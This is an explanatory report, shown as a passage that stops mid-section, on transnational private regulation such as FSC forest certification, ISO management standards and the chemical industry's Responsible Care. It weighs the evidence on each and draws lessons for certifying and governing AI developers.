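# Transnational private regulation and orchestration as models for AI governance

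## What is transnational private regulation, and how does it govern without a state?

Transnational private regulation consists of rules for conduct across borders that are made, monitored or enforced mostly by non-state bodies, such as companies, trade associations, campaign groups and standards organisations. In a simplified example from the timber trade, a furniture chain in Germany tells its suppliers that from next year it will buy only certified wood. One supplier gets its logs from a company in Bolivia. German officials have no power over Bolivian forests, and Bolivian law does not change. But the logging company wants to keep the sale, so it hires an auditor, whose checklist includes practices the company has never followed, such as leaving trees standing along streams and capping the yearly harvest. The company changes how it cuts, receives a certificate and continues to sell its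 logs.

The checklist in such a case might come from the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private body founded in 1993. In *Sustainable Businesses in the Global Era*, the political scientist Ben Cashore traces the FSC to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, where governments failed to agree on a global forest convention, mainly because they disagreed over sovereignty. Environmental groups and their allies then bypassed the governments and wrote their own rules for responsible forestry.

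Forestry fits a wider pattern that the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal describe in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2009). Production had spread over many countries, and treaties regulated it poorly. Sweatshop scandals and disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak raised public demand for control, while most businesses fought mandatory rules. Voluntary schemes developed in response to both pressures.

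### How it differs from codes, treaties and law

A single firm that regulates itself can rewrite its code of conduct at any time. In the timber case, by contrast, outsiders wrote the rule, checked compliance and could withhold the reward. The distinction is less clear when a whole industry regulates its members. The Pacific Institute's draft literature review (2013) counts rules that groups of organisations make for themselves as self-regulation too, but a trade association that can expel members has power over them that a company does not have over itself.

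Treaties bind states, so a forest treaty would have obliged Bolivia to pass a law and then enforce it. *Hybrid Institutional Complexes in Global Governance* notes that only treaties and some formal intergovernmental bodies can make legally binding rules for states, and that even these rules are often weakly enforced. Private rules apply directly to companies, but a company can refuse to accept them. Domestic law applies to everyone in the territory, whether or not they consent, and a government can fine or shut down a company that breaks it. A private regulator can only withdraw a certificate, contract or membership that the company wants.

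Public and private rules still often mix. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Transnational Private Regulation* (Partiti, Bijlmakers and Delimatsis, 2022) defines such regulation as rules that public authorities take no direct part in setting, though the rules may connect to legal requirements and officials may join the coalitions that write them. Its examples vary in how closely they are tied to public rules. Industry schemes arose to implement the sustainability requirements of the EU's Renewable Energy Directive, while the International Swaps and Derivatives Association wrote standard contract terms for derivatives trading, a field with few public rules.

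Although the state did not write the forestry rule, its courts enforce the contracts and trademarks used to apply it. The furniture chain can sue a supplier that breaks its contract, and trademark law prohibits an uncertified sawmill from printing the label on its planks.

Some standards need monitoring and penalties even when joining is voluntary. Abbott and Snidal distinguish these regulatory standards from technical ones that merely coordinate. Once everyone uses the same screw thread, nobody gains by using another, so the standard more or less enforces itself. Careful logging of forests is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better if all complied, but each does better by cheating whatever the others do, so a logging standard has to be enforced. Much of AI safety has the same structure, since a developer that skips an expensive test gains time on its rivals.

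### The governance triangle

In *The Governance Triangle* (2009), Abbott and Snidal place each scheme in a triangle with states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at its corners, according to each group's share in governing it. Intergovernmental bodies are grouped with states. The triangle has seven zones: three where one group dominates, three where two do, and a central zone where all three have a significant part (Abbott and Snidal, *International Regulation Without International Government*, 2010).

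Ordinary law sits at the state corner. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety code, is near the firm corner, and the Gold Standard, a carbon credit certification scheme run by civil society groups, is near the NGO corner. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the leading standard for carbon accounting, falls between the firm and NGO corners because a research institute and a business council developed it together. Schemes such as the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, in which governments, companies and civil society groups oversee the disclosure of payments for oil, gas and minerals, are in the centre.

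The position matters because regulating is several jobs, and the groups are good at different ones. Abbott and Snidal divide the work into five stages:

- **Agenda-setting:** someone gets the problem recognised as one that needs a rule.
- **Negotiation:** the parties settle what the rule requires.
- **Implementation:** firms build the rule into their daily work.
- **Monitoring:** someone checks whether they did.
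- **Enforcement:** someone rewards compliance or penalises its absence.

A scheme needs four competencies to get through these stages. Independence means freedom from influence by those the rule governs. Representativeness means that the people the rule affects have a voice in it. Expertise covers technical knowledge and knowledge of how to regulate. Operational capacity is the money, staff and authority to act, including authority inside the firms whose conduct has to change.

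Business, NGOs and states each lack some of what effective regulation requires. Abbott (2012), in *Engaging the Public and the Private in Global Sustainability Governance*, credits business with resources, expertise and managerial authority, but notes that firms' own standards are typically less demanding. NGOs are independent of business and want stricter standards, but they have less money, and it is often unclear whom they represent. States can claim to represent their citizens, but their inspectors have no authority beyond their borders. The main argument for mixed schemes is that one group's strengths can fill another's gaps.

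The parties to a mixed scheme rarely bargain as equals. Abbott describes firms as having "go-it-alone power", because they can launch a moderate standard of their own to head off a strict one, and "inclusion power", because others struggle to run an effective scheme that firms refuse to join. In forestry, industry and landowner associations set up programmes to compete with the FSC, and Cashore calls these programmes more flexible and business-dominated. NGO participation is also a concern in AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) urges standards bodies to include civil society groups from the agenda-setting stage and to ensure they have the money and independence to act as watchdogs.

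A scheme can also skip whole stages. Abbott and Snidal note that the Global Reporting Initiative largely limits itself to publishing standards for how companies report on their social and environmental effects, and does not monitor, certify or enforce the use of those standards. When someone presents an AI standard as regulation, readers can quickly check how many of the five stages it covers.

Governments without a seat in a private scheme can still influence it through orchestration. They steer a target through willing intermediaries, whom they can support and endorse but not command. In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) distinguish orchestration from delegation, in which the intermediary receives authority that the grantor can revoke and stays under the grantor's control.

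### When buyers do the enforcing

The timber case belongs to a narrower class that Cashore calls non-state market-driven governance. Its authority comes from buyers along the supply chain who prefer or demand compliant goods. Cashore gives five criteria:

- Governments do not require anyone to comply.
- The scheme has standing institutions through which groups in society can feed in views and the rules can adapt.
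- The rules address enduring social and environmental problems.
- The market supplies the incentive to comply.
- Someone verifies compliance.

Cashore holds that systems that meet these criteria differ fundamentally from Responsible Care, the Equator Principles (social and environmental rules for banks that finance large projects) and the UN Global Compact. Companies that join the Global Compact pledge to follow a list of principles, but no auditor checks whether they do, and no buyer pays more for their goods. A market-driven scheme can come closer to what Cashore calls "hard law" in the private sector. Joining is voluntary, but companies that join must pass the audits or lose the certificate and the customers who insist on it.

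Dependence on buyers makes it hard to decide how strict a standard should be, a problem that recurs throughout this subject. If the standard is too strict, companies that adopt it lose out to rivals that do not, so they leave or never join, and if it is too lax, it may not address the problem. Cashore observes that the first companies to accept forest certification were already working close to the standard, so little changed on the ground at first. Companies like the Bolivian logger in the opening example, which had to change its practices, are harder to win over, but a scheme must eventually do so. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics who write for policymakers, describes the hoped-for growth as a chicken-and-egg process in which more certified supply leads to more demand, which draws in more supply. Cashore hopes that companies will eventually comply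 as a matter of routine, without working out each year whether it pays.

Technology companies have already faced this kind of pressure over their hardware. The sociologist Tim Bartley searched the websites of the 25 most valuable brands of 2014 for supplier codes of conduct. Google had none at first but adopted one when it began making devices. Even Oracle and SAP, which sell mainly to other businesses, had such standards.

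### Paying for what nobody can see

A buyer can judge the colour of a table in the shop, and after a few years knows whether the joints hold. But neither inspecting nor using the table will reveal how the logger treated the forest, because the table looks the same and lasts as long either way. Economists call goods with such hidden qualities credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word.

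Markets in credence goods tend to work badly without intervention. Any timber seller can claim to log carefully, so buyers learn nothing from the claim and will not pay extra for it. The careful logger then bears a higher cost without getting a higher price. A certificate is meant to solve this problem by showing buyers which timber was carefully logged. It works only if buyers have grounds to trust the issuer, because they cannot check the quality of the audit any more than they could check the logging.

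Several of the qualities that matter most in AI are of this kind. A company that rents a language model soon learns whether it writes good code, but not whether the developer obtained the training data lawfully or tested, before release, whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. A year without an accident is little evidence that a rare one will not happen. The case for certificates is therefore at least as strong in AI as in timber, but so is the doubt about demand. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, concedes that many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand. Buyers may not care about the qualities a certificate reveals, especially when the harm would fall on someone else.

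### Who checks, and who checks the checker

Conformity assessment is the general name for finding out whether something meets a standard. What matters most is who does it:

| Type | Who assesses | In timber | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | The supplier itself | A logger declares that it follows the rules | A developer publishes its own test results |
| Second-party | The customer, or someone acting for it | A furniture chain sends its own inspector | A bank examines a model before it signs a contract |
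| Third-party | A body independent of both | An outside auditor visits the forest | An outside auditor examines the developer's procedures |

Only third-party assessment leads to certification in the strict sense, which is written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. Even then, the auditor may not be fully independent, because the company under audit usually pays for the work.

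Certification involves three separate roles. The standard-setter writes the requirements, the certifier audits companies against them, and the accreditor examines whether the certifier is competent and impartial. Separating the roles guards against obvious conflicts of interest, such as a standard-setter earning more when it passes more companies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, writes standards but certifies nobody. An "ISO certificate" is often mistaken for ISO's own work, but another firm issues it, and its worth depends on that firm and on whoever accredited it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* adds law as a further layer. In its scheme, regulation sets minimum requirements, standards turn them into technical specifications, and certifiers verify that companies meet those specifications.

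### Where a private rule can attach in AI

Timber passes from forest to sawmill to shop, and a rule can attach at each sale. AI has a supply chain as well. In simplified form it has six positions:

| Position | What it does | Where a private rule can attach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs or produces the processors that train and run models | Conditions of sale and support |
| Cloud provider | Rents out computing power in data centres | Terms of service; suspension of an account |
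| Model developer | Trains the model and offers it as a service or a download | Certificates that customers demand; the developer's own terms for its customers |
| Application builder | Turns the model into a product, such as a legal assistant | The developer's terms; the purchasing rules of client firms |
| Distributor | Brings models or products to users, as app stores and model-hosting sites do | Listing rules; removal |
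| User | Puts the product to work | Terms of use; an employer's policy |

In the timber case, a buyer imposed the rule on firms further up the supply chain by refusing to buy. In AI, a supplier can also impose rules on firms further down the chain by refusing to supply them. A cloud provider can close an account, and a developer can bar certain uses in its acceptable use policy, the part of its terms that lists what customers may not do. The developer can also add a flow-down clause, which requires the application builder to impose the same duty on its own customers. Such refusals are most effective at a chokepoint, a product or service that many firms need and few supply. Advanced chips are the clearest example. Payment networks, which are outside the supply chain but serve most of its members, are another.

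Two features of the industry weaken these points of attachment. First, some companies hold several positions at once. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models, builds applications and operates an app store. When one company is both supplier and customer, a condition of sale becomes an internal policy, which is a form of self-regulation. Second, some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. The licence may forbid a use, but the developer has no service to withdraw from a user who ignores it.

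The table also omits people who do not make, buy or use the product. Someone living downstream of the Bolivian forest cannot put pressure on a company by cancelling an order, and neither can someone who would be harmed by an AI-assisted attack on a hospital. Private rules protect these people only when someone in the chain chooses to act for them or has a legal reason to.

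## What has forestry certification achieved?

Governments left the Rio summit without a forest convention. A year later, the groups that founded the FSC divided its votes among interest groups instead of countries. Members join an environmental, social or economic chamber. Each chamber holds a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries, so neither timber companies nor campaigners can outvote everyone else. The FSC now has over 1,200 members, and they do not agree easily. According to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), they debated 49 motions ahead of that year's General Assembly, voted on 36 and passed 16.

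The FSC published its core principles in 1994 and has revised them since. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) lists all ten, which range from obeying the law and respecting the rights of workers and indigenous peoples to planning the harvest, monitoring its effects and looking after forests of high conservation value. More than two dozen countries have national standards that turn these principles into indicators an auditor can check on site.

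### From the forest to the shop

Suppose the Bolivian logging company is certified, and one of its logs will become a table sold by the German furniture chain. An accredited certifier inspected the forest before issuing the certificate. The certificate lasts five years, and the certifier returns every year. If the certifier finds a fault, it issues a corrective action request, and a company that is slow to fix the fault can lose its certificate.

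That covers only the forest. A certified log looks like any other once it leaves, so each firm that buys and processes it needs a second kind of certificate, for chain of custody. The sawmill records how much certified wood it buys and may sell only a matching amount of planks as certified, after allowing for sawdust and offcuts. It writes its certificate code on the invoice. The table factory does the same. If the factory mixes in uncertified wood, that wood has to meet a lower standard, called controlled wood, which rules out illegal logging and some other bad sources. The label then says "mix". If one firm in the chain has no certificate, the firms after it can't sell the wood or the table as certified.

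Most FSC certificates cover intermediate links in the supply chain. At the end of 2025, FSC counted 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates and 1,678 forest management certificates, a ratio of about forty to one.

Auditing is weak because each auditor sees one company's books but not the matching records of its suppliers and customers. A trader who buys ten truckloads of certified wood and sells fifteen may therefore pass its audit if its paperwork looks tidy. The FSC looks for such gaps by comparing both sides of transactions in supply chains it considers risky, and in 2025 it launched a digital tool, FSC Trace, for recording sales. But after thirty years, it still cannot routinely compare the total certified wood sold with the total cut. In 2025 its members voted only to evaluate a system that would track volumes for every certificate holder.

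### Why retailers joined and landowners built a rival

Few shoppers asked for certified wood in the 1990s, but campaigners pressed retailers to sell it. The Rainforest Action Network, an American campaign group, protested outside branches of Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, until the company promised in 1999 to favour certified wood. The British chain B&Q had acted earlier under similar pressure. A retailer with hundreds of stores is easy to protest against, and it cannot inspect forests on several continents itself. Certification allowed retailers to respond to the protesters, and suppliers paid for the audits.

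Loggers had less reason to be enthusiastic, but Blackman and colleagues describe forest owners in the northern Mexican state of Durango who sought certificates so they could sell to Europe. In southern Mexico, the push came from the government. Its environment ministry lacked the staff to enforce forestry law and offered economic and regulatory incentives to owners who joined the FSC. This supposedly market-driven scheme therefore relied partly on orchestration. At least 100 Mexican forest operations had obtained certificates since 1996, but only 48 certificates were active when Blackman and colleagues wrote, so many owners evidently decided that theirs were not worth keeping.

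Landowners who disliked the FSC's terms could also use a rival scheme. In 1999 associations of European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). Many of them represented families with small woodlands, for whom FSC audits were expensive, and they objected to giving environmental groups a large say over private land. PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its benchmark instead of applying a single forest standard worldwide. One of these is the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American paper and timber industry had started as its own code. PEFC's stakeholder members include European confederations of forest owners and paper producers, but also an international federation of wood workers' unions (PEFC, 2025).

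Competition made the schemes more alike. The American industry programme at first relied on companies to report on themselves, then added independent audits, a product label and outsiders on its board, all of which the FSC already had. The FSC allowed labels on mixed products and simplified its procedures for small forests. Buyers gained more certified wood to choose from, and the industry's code became harder to dismiss as self-regulation. But the FSC lost some of its power to insist on strict requirements, because an owner who finds one too costly can leave and still sell timber certified by another scheme. The state of Hesse withdrew more than 340,000 hectares of state forest from the FSC, according to Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, and the share of German forest under the stricter labels fell by almost four percentage points in 2024. PEFC had certified more than 70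 per cent of the country's forest by 2020.

### How much forest, and where

FSC certificates covered 171.4 million hectares at the end of 2025. PEFC certificates covered more than 296 million, or over 7 per cent of the world's forest, according to Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* (2026). Some owners hold both certificates, and the two areas overlapped by about 95 million hectares in mid-2020, according to *Double certification FSC and PEFC* by the certifier BM Certification. If the overlap is still near that size, the two schemes together cover about 9 per cent of the world's forest.

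Little of the certified area is in the tropics, although tropical deforestation was a main reason for founding the FSC. Only 13.5 million of the FSC's hectares, about 8 per cent, are tropical. PEFC reports its area by region instead of climate, and North America and Europe accounted for 84 per cent of it in September 2025. PEFC's area in Africa is small, but it grew from 3.1 million hectares in September 2025 to 5.6 million in the figures PEFC (2026) released a few months later.

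### Did the forests change?

Selection bias affects much of the research on certification. Suppose one forest loses one hectare in a thousand each year and its neighbour loses five. The first owner applies for a certificate because he would have to change almost nothing to pass, while the second does not apply. A researcher who later compares the two forests would wrongly credit the certificate with saving four hectares in a thousand each year. In Mexico, the early promoters of certification deliberately approached forests that already had good managers.

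Blackman and colleagues combined certification records with satellite images of tree loss from 2001 to 2012 for 3,010 Mexican forest units with logging permits, 64 of which held an FSC certificate at some point. The certified units were on average about six times as large as the others, farther from cities and mostly communal property. To keep such differences from biasing the results, the researchers compared each unit with itself before and after certification, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a capable manager. They also matched each certified unit with up to four uncertified ones in the same region that had seemed about as likely to become certified, which left 205 units. They found no detectable effect on clearing, either overall or when they looked only at the north or the south, or at the two years before a certificate, when owners prepare for the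 audit.

This is good evidence against a large effect and weaker evidence against a modest one. Landowners in the sample cleared only about 0.1 per cent of their land a year, so certification could prevent little clearing. The margins of error are also wide enough that certification could have reduced clearing by perhaps a quarter without the reduction being detected. Satellite images of clearing also do not show how carefully crews treat streams or soil.

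Audit records give some idea of what certification has achieved. In *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?*, Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014) examined 1,162 corrective action requests issued to 35 certified Mexican forests. Most dealt with minor procedural matters, and they more often concerned social, economic and legal issues than environmental changes on the ground. An earlier study of Bolivia by Nebel and colleagues, summarised in the 2015 paper, found that certification probably brought "only small direct improvement in management". But in a sample of 129 certified operations in 21 countries, included in the same summary, most requests demanded substantive changes, so auditors do not simply approve whatever they find.

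The most encouraging result on deforestation comes from Indonesia. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compares 67 villages that overlapped with certified logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, with 33 matched villages in ordinary concessions. Based on how forest loss changed in each group after about 2006, when most of the certificates were issued, it estimates that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points. It also reports less air pollution and fewer respiratory infections, but almost four square kilometres more forest with gaps per village, probably from selective logging.

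The deforestation figure deserves caution because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, the loosest threshold in common use, and all the certified villages were in four companies' concessions. The formula as printed also subtracts the forest lost between 2006 and 2008 from the forest lost between 2000 and 2006, so it compares six years with two. A village that lost forest at a constant rate would appear to improve, and the higher that rate, the larger the apparent improvement.

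The evidence is stronger for wildlife. In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) set up camera traps at 474 places in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, in seven certified concessions and seven uncertified ones nearby. They estimate from nearly 1.3 million photos that mammal encounter rates were 1.5 times as high in the certified concessions. The ratio was 2.7 for animals over 100 kilograms and 2.5 for forest elephants. They found no difference for animals under 10 kilograms.

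That pattern suggests hunting as the cause, since hunters prefer large animals and large animals recover slowly. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest. Certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, provide workers with other meat and pay for ranger patrols, and the researchers found fewer signs of hunting on their land. The study has no measurements from before certification, so the companies that joined may already have controlled hunting well. Zwerts and colleagues matched the pairs on elevation and on distance to roads, rivers and settlements, but could not match them on how they were managed. Still, the differences are large and are the kind that the required practices should produce.

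Reviews of the wider literature find limited evidence and mixed results. Matias and colleagues (2024), in *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity*, pooled results from a search that found 57 studies. They report more plant species in certified areas, while effects on mammals depended on the species' traits. Doswald, Murat and Prowse (2025), in *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests*, included only studies that could support a causal claim about developing countries. They found five, including one about coffee, and judged them too few and too different to combine. The coffee study and the Kalimantan study reported less deforestation. The journal version of the Mexican study and a study of community concessions in Latin America found no significant effect. The fifth found less tree loss in Indonesia, no effect in Gabon and more loss in Brazil.

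Comparing whole countries reveals little about what certification has achieved. Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer (2026), in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*, found no sign that countries with more certified forest lost less forest between 2013 and 2023. The FSC instead cites a study of 70 countries by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko, which found a positive effect on forest cover, strongest in lower-middle-income countries. Countries do not adopt certification at random, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, so other differences between them could affect both results. Neither scheme publishes complete maps of its certified forests, which researchers would need to measure losses inside them. A national effect would be surprising in any case, because much tropical forest is cleared for crops and cattle, and people who want farmland have no use for a timber certificate.

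Certification probably changes specific practices in participating forests, especially when the standard requires something concrete, such as closing a road. The evidence that it slows deforestation is weak.

### When import laws joined in

From 2008 governments in the main importing countries began to act on illegal timber, which gave companies a new reason to want certificates. The United States extended the Lacey Act, an old wildlife-trafficking law, to wood cut in breach of another country's laws. The EU Timber Regulation, which took effect in 2013, banned illegal timber and required importers to carry out due diligence, which meant finding out where the wood came from, assessing the risk that it was illegal and reducing that risk. An importer could count a certificate in the risk assessment, though it did not prove legality. Partiti and colleagues cite the regulation as a case where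 public law creates a role for private rules.

Buyers who ask for a certificate to show legal compliance want to satisfy an inspector, so their demand no longer depends on whether shoppers care. Legal demand can also grow quickly. When the European Commission recognised a PEFC scheme for proving compliance with its renewable energy law, 109 companies obtained certificates within six months of the launch, according to Wood Central. Both schemes are now preparing for the EU's newer deforestation law, which asks importers to show that their goods do not come from recently cleared land and to supply the coordinates of the plot. The EU has delayed and revised that law, so the schemes are investing in services for requirements that keep changing.

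The law can also shift demand towards a lower standard, since legal logging is not necessarily careful logging. Indonesia requires exporters to use its own legality system, SVLK. *'Glocalizing' land-use and forest governance in the tropics* reports that holders of logging concessions there prefer SVLK to voluntary schemes, though some also obtain FSC certificates because foreign buyers do not know SVLK. A private scheme can maintain a standard above the legal minimum only while some customers want it.

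### Four conditions to look for in AI

Certification took hold mainly in timber that passed through well-known European and North American companies. Four features of that trade explain much of this uptake, and we can check whether AI shares them.

The pressure began with visible brands such as Home Depot, which had storefronts where people could protest and customers who could shop elsewhere. In AI, the equivalent would be a company that sells a developer's model to the public under its own brand. The question is whether such a company has ever lost business, or feared losing it, because of how the developer trained or tested the model.

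Wood is also traceable, at least in principle, because a sawmill cannot turn ten cubic metres of logs into fifteen of planks. An AI model is harder to trace because its developer can change it without renaming the product. Customers would need some way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one the auditor examined, with the same safeguards switched on.

Concentrated buyers mattered because a few retail chains could change the terms for thousands of suppliers, who had few other ways to reach the same shoppers. The largest customers' leverage over a frontier AI developer depends on their share of its revenue and on how many rival suppliers they could realistically switch to. If they need the developer more than it needs them, they cannot insist on a certificate.

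Trees take decades to grow, so a forest changes little during a five-year certificate with yearly visits, and the principles from 1994 needed revision but not replacement. If writing an AI standard and finishing an audit takes longer than a model stays in use before its developer replaces or substantially alters it, the certificate will be issued for a model that customers have already stopped using.

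## What do ISO management standards and industry codes change in firms?

The most widespread private standards are management-system standards, which cover how an organisation plans, documents and reviews its work but set no required level of performance. ISO publishes the two best known, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment. FSC standards, by contrast, do set performance requirements, so an auditor can fail a logging company for cutting trees beside a stream. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists about 1.47 million ISO 9001 certificates and 676,000 ISO 14001 certificates worldwide. The FSC has fewer than 1,700 certificates for forest management.

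### How ISO writes a standard

ISO is a network of 174 national standards bodies, one per country. Some are government agencies and others are private associations. They do the drafting in committees, and each body chooses which committees to join as a participating member. ISO describes the route from idea to standard as follows:

- **Proposal:** The committee's participating members vote for three months. A simple majority must approve the project, and at least five members must promise to take part and name experts.
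- **Drafting:** A working group writes the text. Its experts act in their own right and do not represent their countries.
- **Committee:** The participating members comment on successive drafts until they reach consensus.
- **Enquiry:** All full members of ISO can vote, again for three months. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.
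- **Approval:** A final yes-or-no vote lasts two months and uses the same thresholds.

Suppose a committee has 30 participating members and 60 countries vote. The draft standard needs support from 20 of the 30 members, but it fails if any 16 of the 60 countries vote against it. Countries that had no part in writing a standard can therefore help block it.

Environmental groups have a third of the votes in the FSC, whereas in ISO they have to persuade their national body, which casts one vote per country and also hears from companies. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, note that multinational corporations contributed heavily to ISO 14001. The standard also has to suit every kind of organisation, so it could hardly set the same emissions limit for a bakery and an oil refinery.

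### A certified factory that still pollutes

ISO 14001 follows a cycle called plan-do-check-act. Imagine a paint factory that releases 100 tonnes of solvent vapour a year.

In the planning step, the factory's managers list the ways it affects its surroundings and the laws that apply to it. They then set targets, including a cut in solvent vapour to 98 tonnes. To carry out the plan, they make someone responsible for solvents, train the staff and write procedures for handling and spills. To check progress, the factory measures its vapour and runs an internal audit, which finds that night-shift workers leave the lids off the mixing tanks. In the last step, the managers deal with the cause, review the year's results and set a target for the next year.

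An outside auditor then checks for evidence that the factory has done all this. If the records are in order and the staff can explain their duties, the factory gets its certificate even though it releases 98 tonnes. A rival that releases 20 tonnes but never applied has no certificate.

Even a factory with a record of breaking the law can join. Potoski and Prakash point out that members must commit to legal compliance but do not have to show that their compliance has improved.

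A new edition of ISO 14001 came out in April 2026. ISO promotes it as a shift from maintaining processes to achieving measurable results, but DNV's *ISO 14001 revision*, a certification company's guide to the changes, reports that the drafters chose to limit new requirements. The final draft, ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), still contains no specific criteria for environmental performance, so the paint factory could probably keep its modest target.

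### Do certified firms behave better?

Some firms break environmental law on purpose, and others because nobody on site knows what it requires. A management system could reduce this ignorance by requiring someone to list the applicable rules, and an outside audit could discourage deliberate violations.

Potoski and Prakash tested whether ISO 14001 certification improves legal compliance. They studied 3,709 American facilities that count as major sources of air pollution, of which 151 were certified by December 2001. For each facility, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance. Because facilities choose whether to get certified, the researchers first estimated how likely each was to do so from factors such as its size, past record and number of inspections. They then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, correcting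 for unmeasured traits that might influence both. They conclude that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

Most of that effect comes from the statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and uncertified facilities 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year. The adjusted effect is larger because, according to the model, the facilities that joined would otherwise have done worse than the rest. Even the unadjusted figures may contain an error, because the paper also gives 11.4 per cent as the average for the whole sample, which is impossible if the 96 per cent of facilities that were uncertified averaged 12.5. The margin of error on the main estimate runs from roughly 1 to 14 percentage points. But several other statistical models also showed an improvement,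 so a modest improvement is more likely than none.

The improvement also depended on the state. Facilities that received more government inspections were more likely to adopt the standard, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that it would work if the law were weaker. They measured compliance with existing, detailed rules that inspectors enforced, but where the law sets no limit, a firm can comply without changing anything.

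Pollution is a separate outcome from compliance, and Prakash and Potoski report in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less as well. But certified facilities differ greatly in how seriously they take the standard. Some follow it all year, while others write the manual, tidy up before the auditor's visit and otherwise carry on as before, which researchers call decoupling. Facilities that implement ISO 14001 well have better environmental performance than uncertified ones, but those that implement it badly do not, even though they hold the same certificate. A comparison of all certified facilities with uncertified ones can therefore show no significant difference.

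Pressure from customers may make decoupling more common. Ford, for example, required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates, which is one way the standard spread along supply chains. Potoski and Prakash put the cost of setting up the system and passing the first audit at from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. A supplier that wants the certificate only to keep a customer has good reason to spend as little as possible beyond that.

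The business benefits of ISO 9001 look larger. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, followed nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, jobs and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching cannot rule out that ambitious companies were both more likely to seek a certificate and more likely to grow. If the certificate did cause these differences, it increased sales more than it improved safety, which makes sense for a standard that firms often adopt to win customers.

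Alongside the 2026 edition of ISO 14001, ISO (2026) publicised preliminary research on 83 countries, led by the Standards Council of Canada. In that research, a 1 per cent rise in certificates was associated with a 0.14 per cent fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output. Like the national comparisons of forest certification, this does not establish that certification caused the change. A country whose economy shifts from steel to software, for example, may gain certificates and emit less per dollar without one causing the other.

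### An industry code without outside checks

The American chemical industry tried a management code that had no outside audit. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, write that the industry's reputation collapsed in the 1980s, especially after the Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the failures of careless companies also hurt the careful ones.

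In 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but, like ISO 14001, let each company set its own targets. One code called for continuing reductions in waste and releases, which a company could achieve by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox observe, by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

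King and Lenox examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a fairly harmless solvent. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they calculated to be normal for a facility of its size and branch of the industry.

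Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began. They did not improve faster afterwards, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm with itself over time, though this test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members at the start, which would have exaggerated how much dirtier they were. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement.

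Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half. A typical member could truthfully report large reductions under Responsible Care, but companies outside the programme did at least as well. Only a comparison with non-members could show that the code had not measurably reduced emissions.

By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry reply in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Third-party certification of the management system followed. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report that credits his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. This testimony about the reform is encouraging,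 but it does not establish that members' emissions then fell faster than those of other firms.

ISO 14001 may have worked where Responsible Care failed because only ISO 14001 had auditors. The two studies fit this explanation but do not prove it, because one measured legal compliance and the other measured emissions, and the programmes attracted different firms.

### Why a club needs audits and expulsion

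Potoski and Prakash explain voluntary programmes with the economic theory of clubs. A club good is something many members can enjoy at once but the club can deny to everyone else, such as an uncrowded private swimming pool. In a certification programme, the club good is the reputation that comes with certification. Members earn it by doing work that benefits the public, such as controlling pollution, and they join if the reputation is worth more to them than the work costs.

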